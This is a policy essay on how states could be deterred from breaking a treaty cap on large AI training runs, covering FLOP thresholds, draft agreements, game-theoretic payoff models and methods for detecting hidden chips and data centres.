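# Deterring States from Breaking an International Cap on Large AI Training Runs

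## What would a cap on training runs forbid, and what counts as breaking it?

A training cap is an agreed limit on the computation used to train one AI system. Several research and campaign groups have proposed that states adopt such a cap by treaty, mainly because they expect AI systems far more capable than people to escape human control. No state has accepted one, so the evidence on how well a cap would work comes from draft treaties, formal models of how states might behave, technical studies of computer chips, and the record of earlier arms agreements.

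A state that obeys the cap while a rival cheats could end up far behind, perhaps for good, so the parties (the states that have joined and accepted the cap) need a reason not to break it. Without a treaty, states are deterred partly by fear of each other, because a state that rushes for a decisive lead in AI can expect others to race it, sabotage it or join forces against it. Under a cap, those other states have agreed to restrict themselves. The rest of the analysis depends on whether the fear of them survives that restriction. The answer depends a good deal on details that may look minor, such as what the limit applies to and how many chips it takes to exceed it.

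### What a FLOP limit measures

A language model is, physically, a very long list of numbers called parameters. Developers train it by feeding it text, checking how badly it predicts the next fragment (a token), and nudging the numbers so that it does slightly better next time. A training run is that process from start to finish. Each arithmetic operation on decimal numbers along the way is one FLOP, and the total measures the size of the run. (Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed. A cap limits the total.)

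For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total well enough:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters that handle each token and D is the number of tokens. Every token costs about two operations per parameter on the way through the model, and about four more to work out the corrections. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, which multiplies out to about 3.3e24 FLOP. The notation 1e24 means a one followed by 24 zeros.

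The cap uses FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, as a proxy for capability because models have so far become more capable as runs grew. FLOP is also practical to measure. A developer can estimate it before starting a run, and an inspector can calculate an upper bound from outside, since a given stock of chips can do only so much arithmetic in a month. Capability can't be estimated or bounded this way, because developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes long after.

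Computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. Better algorithms and data let developers get more out of the same amount of computation every year, so a fixed limit permits steadily more capable systems. Any draft agreement that counts FLOP has to deal with this.

### What the drafts would forbid

The fullest draft comes from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose staff think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits all training runs above 1e24 FLOP. Runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

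Post-training, the further training that developers use to teach an existing model to follow instructions or reason at length, would have a lower cap of 1e23. The cap is lower because a state that starts from a finished model already has most of the work done, and a modest amount of extra training can change what the model can do. A treaty would also have to settle how to count several small rounds of training on the same model, or states could easily evade the lower cap by dividing up the training.

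The draft also limits hardware by barring anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and an H100-equivalent is any quantity of other chips with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would restrict even what a university laboratory or a small firm could afford.

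Runs in the monitored band go through a process similar to licensing. Before a run starts, the state files the training code and an estimate of the FLOP with an international agency, whose staff get supervised access to the data. They may ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. The run may go ahead if the agency has not replied or asked for more time within thirty days. The governing council can also grant exceptions by a two-thirds vote, even above 1e24 FLOP, for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety evaluations. These exceptions are sensible but carry a risk, since a large licensed run is presumably a good place to hide unlicensed work.

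A limit of 1e24 is below the computation used to train many existing models. Scher and colleagues give about 4e24 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, and about 5e24 for gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The largest runs are much bigger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training computation, put xAI's Grok 4 at roughly 5e26 in 2025, five hundred times the limit, and there is little reason to think later flagships were smaller. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to roughly 7e23 by the rule of thumb, so it would have been just under the limit but would have needed a permit.

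Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit because, they argue, nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. To limit drift in the proxy, they would also restrict research, including work on better training algorithms. But they would leave existing AI in use, so every party would keep models more capable than any it could lawfully train from scratch, and a party that cheated would start from those models.

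An earlier treaty draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil also sets its "Moratorium Threshold" at 1e24, and begins regulation at 1e21, a tenth of MIRI's monitoring threshold. But it forbids states to develop, deploy, transfer, possess or use systems above the moratorium threshold, for civilian or military purposes. Read literally, that covers DeepSeek-R1, whose parameters are stored on hard drives all over the world, so many parties would be in breach on the day the treaty took effect. The draft also bans human-level AI regardless of the computation involved, and requires the parties to review the threshold at least once a year to account for better algorithms.

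That draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and faster to process. A government looking for a loophole could claim that such operations do not count. Negotiators could fix this quickly, but the example shows how much a judgment that a state broke the cap can depend on the unit of measurement.

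Plan A, which the AI Futures Project (the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario) put forward in 2026, would instead pause development at a level of capability. This directly limits what people fear, and better algorithms do not weaken it, but breaches are harder to prove. Showing that a party has crossed 1e24 FLOP requires a count of chips and hours, while showing that it has crossed a capability level requires access to the model and a test both sides trust. The accused can always reply that the test is unfair or that the model was never meant for release. Threats work better when everyone can tell what triggers them, which favours a cap set in FLOP. However, a run of 1.1e24 FLOP that produces a mediocre translation system would clearly breach that cap, and hardly anyone would risk a major confrontation over it.

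### How many chips, and for how long

An H100 can do about 1e15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. In a real training run, it loses a good part of that waiting for data and for other chips, so 4e14 useful operations a second is a reasonable estimate. At that rate, 16 chips do 6.4e15 operations a second and would need about 156 million seconds, or five years, to do 1e24 operations. A thousand chips would need 2.5 million seconds, or about a month.

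| H100-equivalents | Time to 1e22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | Time to 1e23 FLOP (ceiling for further training) | Time to 1e24 FLOP (ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

The bottom row is idealised, because no developer could spread such a small job across so many chips without wasting most of them. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve every entry.

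The hardware rule protects the main ban well, because a single cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need five years to break it, and the model would be outdated by then. The rule protects the lower ceiling poorly, since sixteen unmonitored chips can exceed 1e23 FLOP in half a year. MIRI's draft prohibits that much further training of an existing model.

The middle row matters more for a government. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million at the 2025 price, not counting buildings and electricity. Cost would not stop any state that wanted to cheat, but the state would have to get the chips without anyone noticing or take them out of facilities that inspectors already watch.

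Single companies already run data centres on the scale shown in the bottom row. If a cap leaves those data centres in place, the state that hosts them could exceed the limit within a day of deciding to. That state is legally bound, because a treaty obliges it to stay under the cap, but it is not materially bound. A state is materially bound if it could not exceed the cap quickly even if it wanted to, because its chips have been locked or given up, or because it never built them. Two states with identical treaty obligations can therefore differ enormously in how quickly they could exceed the cap.

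### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are not negotiating a cap on training runs. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the Americans prefer to call the technology "super intelligence". Both texts describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, without mentioning a limit on training.

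Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification and does not restrain either country's AI development. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, like the voluntary steps the Cold War powers took to avoid misreading each other, rather than as arms control. That seems right. Even the incident channel is incomplete. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. A cap would need much more than such rules, since a government can hardly vouch for training runs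 it cannot see.

The US and China held more talks in November but did not agree to a cap. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Days before the meeting, his Commerce Department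 had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

The next round of the dialogue was due that month. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date as the 27th. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business press, still treated the round as upcoming on 24 November. It is not established whether the delegations met on the 27th or, if they did, what they settled.

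The hotline between leaders in the Miotti and Wasil treaty now has a rough real-world counterpart. The rest remains a proposal, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for an agreement like theirs does not yet exist.

### Four ways to break a cap

Defection means training above the cap by a party, and it can take several forms that call for quite different responses. Under MIRI's draft, a state must neither conduct a forbidden run nor permit one within its jurisdiction, and if it discovers that a company has started one, it must report and halt it. The run counts as an accident rather than defection if the government does this, but a government that knows of the run and lets it continue has defected.

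The obvious way to break the cap is to train in secret. The state stays in the agreement and lets inspectors visit its declared sites, but trains somewhere else, or trains at a declared site under a false description. The run needs a thousand chips for a month, or more chips for less time, and everyone who knows about it must keep quiet. Deterrence here depends on how likely the run is to be discovered while it can still be stopped.

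In an open breakout, a state expels the inspectors and trains on every chip it has, hoping to gain a decisive lead before other states can respond. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it would match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in about five months. The other states know at once and have to act within the response window, which runs from the start of a defection until a response would come too late to matter. In a secret run, part of that window passes before other states know about the run.

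A more patient government could withdraw legally before training above the cap. The Miotti and Wasil text lets a state withdraw on six months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, a formula also found in arms control treaties. During those months the state must still report large concentrations of chips, but the text doesn't stop it from buying more. It can start a run of any size on the day its obligations lapse. This would not legally be a violation, but it belongs with the other ways of breaking the cap, because a state that leaves in order to train above the cap poses the same danger to those who stay, and because a treaty that punished only violations would encourage states that want to cheat to withdraw instead.

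Finally, a training run can be moved to a country that never joined the agreement. A company could ship its chips and engineers there, or a government could pay for a run there and receive the resulting model. The host country would break no commitment, because it never made one. How far a party is responsible for what its companies do abroad depends on the drafting, and "within its jurisdiction" is open to dispute. Scher and colleagues consider the risk from non-members serious enough to insist on worldwide coverage. They estimate, based on judgement rather than a model, that an agreement between the United States and China alone would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

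An uncommitted state is one that has neither accepted the cap nor declared which side it would take if someone broke it. It may host a violator's data centre or join the states opposing the violator.

### Denial and punishment

States can deter a government from any of these breaches in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes a breach unlikely to succeed. For example, inspectors might find a thousand-chip run in its second week and have its power cut, or the other parties might resume their own training fast enough to keep the violator from gaining a lead. Deterrence by punishment leaves the breach possible but threatens a penalty afterwards, such as sanctions or an end to chip imports. MIRI's draft provides for both, with measures ranging from economic pressure to disrupting a forbidden project.

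Most treaties rely heavily on punishment to deter violations, and punishment might also deter small breaches of a training cap. A state that trained a somewhat oversized medical model would have little to gain and a good deal of trade to lose. Threats of punishment are weaker against a breakout, the most dangerous kind of violation, in which a state tries to get so far ahead that nobody can penalize it. Sanctions would hurt that state if the attempt failed, but if it succeeded, the states that threatened them may no longer be able to impose them, and a government planning a breakout will know this. Deterring a breakout therefore depends mostly on denial, which means making sure the attempt fails. If the state already has 100,000 chips installed, other states have only a few months to stop it.

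## Does a cap make a state more or less willing to cheat?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that arms control for AI would be very unstable, because states would feel "the incentive (and the fear that others will act on this incentive)" to race ahead. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes and disputes this passage. In Aschenbrenner's account, a state may race because it wants the lead or because it fears another state will take it.

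A cap weakens the fear of being left behind, since a state that trusts its rivals to stay under the limit no longer has to race to keep up. But it strengthens ambition, because rivals who have stopped are easier to get ahead of. Without a cap, a developer that trains a somewhat larger model than anyone else will probably lose its lead before long, whereas under a cap it would stay ahead until the other parties notice and restart.

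Under a cap, a smaller run can also be enough to gain a lead. A run of 1e25 FLOP gains nobody a lead while others are training models on the scale of Grok 4, but it is ten times larger than anything MIRI's draft would let the other parties train from scratch. The violator's model would still have to outperform the larger models that the draft leaves in use.

### Four outcomes for two states

Game theorists compare such motives by imagining two states that each choose whether to stay under the cap or train above it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assigns a number to how much a state values each of the four possible outcomes. The paper is about a pause in frontier development, but states face the same choice under a cap.

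| | Rival stays under the cap | Rival trains above it |
|---|---|---|
| **State stays under the cap** | C = 2.5 (mutual restraint) | S = 0.6 (waiting while the rival advances) |
| **State trains above it** | T = 3.2 (unanswered breakout) | R = 1.0 (contested race) |

Gan chose these values for illustration and says that no evidence guides the most important of them. Survival is worth 1 to a state, and sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither state trains above the cap, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and waiting costs 0.2. Under mutual restraint or in a contested race, a state can expect half of the control, so the four values are:

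$$C = 0.9\,(1+2) - 0.2 = 2.5 \qquad T = 0.8\,(1+4) - 0.8 = 3.2$$

$$R = 0.6\,(1+2) - 0.8 = 1.0 \qquad S = 0.8\,(1) - 0.2 = 0.6$$

With these numbers, a state does better by training above the cap whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival complies, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival doesn't. Both states therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if they both complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists define by the order T > C > R > S.

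The table also shows that in Gan's example, a cap makes a state more tempted to race, at least before accounting for inspections and penalties. A state gains 0.4 by racing if its rival is also racing (R minus S), but 0.7 if its rival has stopped (T minus C).

This reverses if C is larger than T while R is still larger than S. A state then prefers to race only if its rival races. In this situation, called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, the only reason to race is fear that the rival will, and a cap that both sides believe in removes that fear.

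### Is a lone breakout worth having?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put their survival first. They reason that a state close to superintelligence would then be in great danger. Nuclear-armed rivals would see that their deterrent was about to fail and might attack the state's data centres before it did. A decisive advantage also requires a very sudden jump in capability, which leaves little time to learn how to control the system, and a system that can defeat great powers could defeat its owner too. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.

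Katzke and Futerman also illustrate the defensive motive with an example. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if the government holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally ruinous, it will build. A cap changes the decision if it convinces the government that the rival's chance of building one is below 10%.

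In a trust dilemma, this reassurance doesn't have to be complete. If q is the chance that the rival complies, a state should comply when

$$qC + (1-q)S \;\ge\; qT + (1-q)R$$

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with invented payoffs: 10 for each state if both comply, 1 for each if both race, and, if only one races, 2 for the racer and 0 for the other. Their printed table reverses the 2 and the 0, but that contradicts their text and is presumably a mistake. With these payoffs, a state should comply if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will comply, so it would keep to the agreement even if it thought its rival was probably cheating. This illustrates their point that verification can be far from perfect when both sides badly want to avoid a race.

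The argument is weaker on the value of T, the payoff from a lone breakout. Most of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe come from two rivals racing. They show that C is better than R, which is equally true in a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, C must also be better than T, so a state must do worse by breaking out alone than by keeping to the cap, even if no rival responds. But rivals can't attack a project they haven't found. A violator with no close rival can take more care, so Gan gives a lone breakout half the catastrophe risk of a race. Some rulers would also welcome more power over their own citizens. The remaining danger is losing control of the AI, and a government's choice depends on how likely and how bad it thinks that would be.

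*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* turns this into a threshold. Count a world where nobody builds superintelligence as 0, winning with a controllable system as W, and losing control as −D. A state that builds alone and loses control with probability d can expect

$$(1-d)\,W - d\,D$$

This is negative, so restraint is better, when d is larger than W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. The harm from losing the race to a rival does not affect the threshold, because it is part of neither T nor C. Similarly, in Gan's table, T would fall to 2.5, the same as C, if a lone breakout carried a 34% risk of catastrophe instead of 20%.

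Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have modelled the race more pessimistically. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that states hurry when the gains they expect from being first outweigh the risks they fear, and that cooperation becomes more stable when the risks weigh more. But their model assumes that one of the two countries will certainly build human-level AI and that they can choose only how much to hurry, so it applies more to racing without a cap than to cheating on one. Root (2026), also at RAND, extends a race model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* to include existential and systemic risks that build up over time, and concludes that these could create conditions for cooperation.

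### How much fear is enough?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to look for states to prefer a moratorium. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In the model, a leading state and a trailing state each either race or pause. If a state that races wins, it loses control of its system 15% of the time, a figure the authors base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes no such risk but is slower. The cost of losing control, written K here, is measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

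$$K \;\ge\; \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)P_{\text{rival}} \;-\; 1$$

Here W is the share of the prize that the loser misses (1 if the winner takes everything), and s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, 0.85. The term σ stands for uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, and P<sub>rival</sub> is the rival's chance of winning if both sides choose the same policy. A racer gets more of a head start over a pausing rival when σ is small. A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even against a rival that keeps racing:

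$$K \;\ge\; \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma}-1\right)P_{\text{rival}} \;-\; 1$$

For two evenly matched states the formulas give these thresholds:

| Conditions | Both race if K is below | Each pauses, whatever the other does, if K is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

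Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma. The lower threshold is fairly easy to meet, since anyone who takes extinction seriously would presumably consider it more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But Roussel and colleagues say the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, because it depends on how much harm governments perceive. They think the perceived harm is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows that officials are worried, but not that they fear losing control more than they want to win, since a government can easily fund a safety institute while it races.

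The model also treats a pause as a slower and safer way to reach superintelligence, so two equally strong states that pause each still have an even chance of winning. A cap that lasted for decades would remove that chance, making restraint less attractive than in the model unless a state valued the existing balance of power as much as an even chance of winning.

Getting both states to pause is harder when they are unevenly matched. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both chose the same policy, in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty. The leader should pause even against a racing rival once K passes about 1.4, but the trailing state should keep racing against a pausing leader until K reaches about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". The leader's caution gives the trailing state a rare chance to overtake, and a cap that binds the leader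 could do the same.

### How likely must a violator think it is to be stopped?

Inspections matter most when T is larger than C, since a state is then tempted to cheat even if it trusts its rival completely. Let p be the chance that the other parties catch the violator and answer in time. If they do, the violator ends up in a contested race and gets R. Otherwise it gets T. The state should comply if

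$$C \;\ge\; pR + (1-p)T \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \;\ge\; \frac{T-C}{T-R}$$

With Gan's values, p must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. It can be that low because a state that cheats risks losing 1.5 (the difference between C and R) to gain 0.7. Here p is the probability that the other parties both discover the run and respond before it achieves its purpose. How much monitoring they need to reach a given p depends on how long they have to respond.

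Gan notes that when the condition is only just met, a breakout attempt would still succeed about 68% of the time. A government that calculates as the model assumes won't try, but one that values control more than the other parties supposed will, and it will probably succeed. Parties that worry about misjudging each other should aim for a chance of failure well above 32%.

The requirement changes quickly when the payoffs do:

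| Change | T | C | R | Smallest p that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's example | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 32% |
| A lone breakout costs nothing to develop | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| A lone breakout is worth less | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 17% |
| Restraint is worth more | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Restraint is worth less | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 55% |
| Being caught is worse | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 26% |
| Control is worth 8 instead of 4 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 50% |

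The second row shows an extreme case of how a cap lets a violator take the lead with a smaller and cheaper run, because its rivals stand still. In Gan's formula, a free breakout would be worth 4.0, and the parties would need a 50% chance of stopping it. Sanctions or sabotage could make being caught worse than an ordinary race, but in this example halving R helps less than modestly improving C.

Deterrence gets harder as the stakes rise, even though restraint also becomes more valuable. If states come to believe that advanced AI confers more power than they had thought, T grows faster than C. Under Gan's other assumptions, the required p approaches 70% as the value of control becomes very large. A cap that comfortably deters cheating while governments see AI as a useful industry may not do so once they see it as the key to world power.

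The condition must also hold for each party separately. If one state could expect 40% of the control instead of half, its C would be 2.14 and its R 0.76, and deterring it would take a p of 43%. Like the trailing state in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the weaker party has more reason to gamble. Negotiators who focus on reassuring the strongest state may therefore overlook the one most likely to cheat.

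### Would frightened governments cheat?

Governments afraid enough of AI to accept a cap could still be tempted to break it. By the thresholds above, a high enough chance of catastrophe brings T below C, so fear can deter cheating on a given cap. But more frightened governments would also agree on a lower cap, and they would then be tempted to train just above it.

A government can find it worthwhile to exceed a cap in secret, wherever the cap is set. When two governments choose a cap together, they weigh the benefits of more capable AI against the risks to both of them. The power that one would gain over the other cancels out, because one side's gain is the other's loss. They therefore set the cap at the point where going further is no longer worth the risk to the pair. For either government alone, however, going further would also bring an advantage over its rival, and that can make it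 worth the risk.

Fear probably deters some governments from a breakout to superintelligence, because the violator would face most of the risk it signed the treaty to avoid. Fear is a much weaker deterrent to a run slightly above the limit, especially if negotiators have set the limit low as a precaution. People already use models trained above MIRI's limit, so an official who proposed a secret run of 5e24 FLOP could easily persuade colleagues that it was safe. Such a breach would give the rival a reason to do the same and teach the violator how to hide a larger run, even though it would not give anyone a decisive lead.

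Fear of catastrophe can also stop the other parties from responding to a breakout. Suppose governments put the risk of catastrophe at 30% for a lone breakout and 60% for a race, and keep Gan's other values. T falls to 2.7, so a p of only 9% would be enough to deter a breakout if the threat to restart were believable. But R falls to 0.4 while S is 0.5, so a party that discovered a breakout would do better to keep waiting than to join a race. A violator that foresees this has no reason to fear discovery. Gan finds the same problem when he uses the higher risks from his full simulation. At the start of the pause, the threat to restart is not credible, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout.

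Governments sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. This amounts to a lower T in the table, but the other parties cannot know in advance how much lower.

### Rewards for staying under the cap

The parties can also deter cheating by making restraint more valuable, which raises C. Suppose each complying state receives a reward worth 0.3. If a state loses the reward as soon as it cheats, C rises to 2.8 and the required p falls from 32% to 18%. If a secret violator keeps collecting the reward until it is caught, T also rises by 0.3, and the required p falls only to 28%. A reward therefore works much better if the state has to show that it is complying before each instalment.

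Shared safety research is a promising reward because it makes restraint less dangerous. In Gan's simulation, an agreement under which the trailing country matches the leader's safety research, with verification by both sides, cuts the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by about a third. In the payoff table, this raises C from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers the required p to about 27%. Gan assumes that a state returns to its own weaker safety programme when it breaks out. In practice it would keep what it had learned, which would also make a breakout safer and cancel some of the effect.

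Technology is another possible reward. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a bargain between a leader and a laggard. In each period, either state can pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery or an accident that harms both. The first to accumulate enough knowledge reaches "transformative AI" and gains a lasting advantage, but nobody knows beforehand how much is enough. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader gives it an older discovery each time the leader makes a new one. If either state breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

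If the leader shares its technology and the laggard agrees to stop racing, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research, and the leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken. Both also suffer fewer accidents. But when the everyday benefits of AI are fairly large and the stakes of reaching transformative AI are high, the deal works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, they can agree only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three behind, the leader refuses to share.

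Stafford and Trager also explain why sharing technology can keep a laggard from racing when paying it would not. If the leader pays the laggard to stop, the gap between them widens every year. Eventually the laggard can no longer race effectively, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and will start racing before then, which gives the leader a reason to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal collapses. Shared technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to race again and the leader keeps to the deal. This difference matters most when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

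The deal can hold without good monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. For some payoffs, the laggard gains by cheating and the deal fails. For others, it still complies, because secret research is expensive and an accident would reveal it.

Stafford and Trager's example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which offers civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only a ban on spreading weapons, and added the promise of technology after other states objected. Stafford and Trager think the treaty would not have been accepted without this promise, though they acknowledge that one historian disputes that the treaty was such a bargain. They also cite research suggesting that states which receive civilian nuclear help are more likely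 to pursue weapons. A reward can therefore raise C while making a later breakout easier.

Shared AI technology has the same drawback, and the model does not fully apply to a cap that binds everyone. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader continues its research and so always has new technology to share. Under a mutual cap, the leader stops too, and once it has shared its existing technology, the laggard has nothing further to lose by cheating. The parties would need a reward that lasts as long as the cap, such as results from licensed medical runs or regular access to monitored data centres.

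## How likely is a secret training run to be found?

In Gan's example, a cap deters a breakout only if the other parties have at least a 32% chance of discovering it and responding in time. Nobody has measured how likely discovery is, since no government has had to look for a forbidden training run. The evidence is engineering studies, a simulation and estimates based on judgement, and much of it comes from groups that want a cap.

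In nuclear verification, states declare their nuclear material, inspectors check the declared sites against those accounts, and a separate effort looks for undeclared sites (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, divide the work on a training cap in much the same way. The parties must track new chips, find existing undeclared chips, and make sure that declared chips do no forbidden training. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

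### Counting the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and in the worst case the parties could halt production. This would need the consent of a few governments, including China's for its own factories, but little new technology.

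Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but it matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings, in a search limited to very large sites. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller firms and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is too high to be reassuring, since a million H100s could pass 1e24 FLOP in under an hour.

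Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states might stockpile chips before a prohibition takes effect, and that they may refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centres. Smuggled chips could also go uncounted, because they may leave no trace in sales records.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. In the simplest method, inspectors visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. These inspections could start at once if governments allowed them. A less intrusive method would have chips report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. This method relies on a secret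 key inside each chip, so Scher and Thiergart think it would first need chips that resist tampering better than today's do.

### Looking for hidden data centres

A large data centre is hard to miss from above, though smaller sites stand out much less. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so the building that houses them needs cooling equipment that looks out of place for its size.

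| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Time to 1e24 FLOP | Visible to satellites if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Doubtful |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | No |

The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who rely heavily on one test of software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than open research. Still, a site with a thousand chips could break MIRI's cap in a month and be too small for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

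Investigators can already use satellites without anyone's permission. Electricity records can add evidence, but only if the local utility cooperates, which a cheating government could prevent. The records also produce many false leads, because smelters and chemical plants use power as steadily as data centres do, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. An investigator with both kinds of evidence can at least discard buildings that look suspicious in only one.

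People may be a better source of evidence than buildings. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and Barnett points out that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable systems, so rivals might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret project. Informants can also reveal projects too small for satellites to detect. But states sometimes keep secrets on this scale for years, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme, and no one can count on a leak coming within the response window.

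### Watching the declared chips

A state could also cheat inside a data centre that inspectors already visit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, the parties could verify rules on training in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

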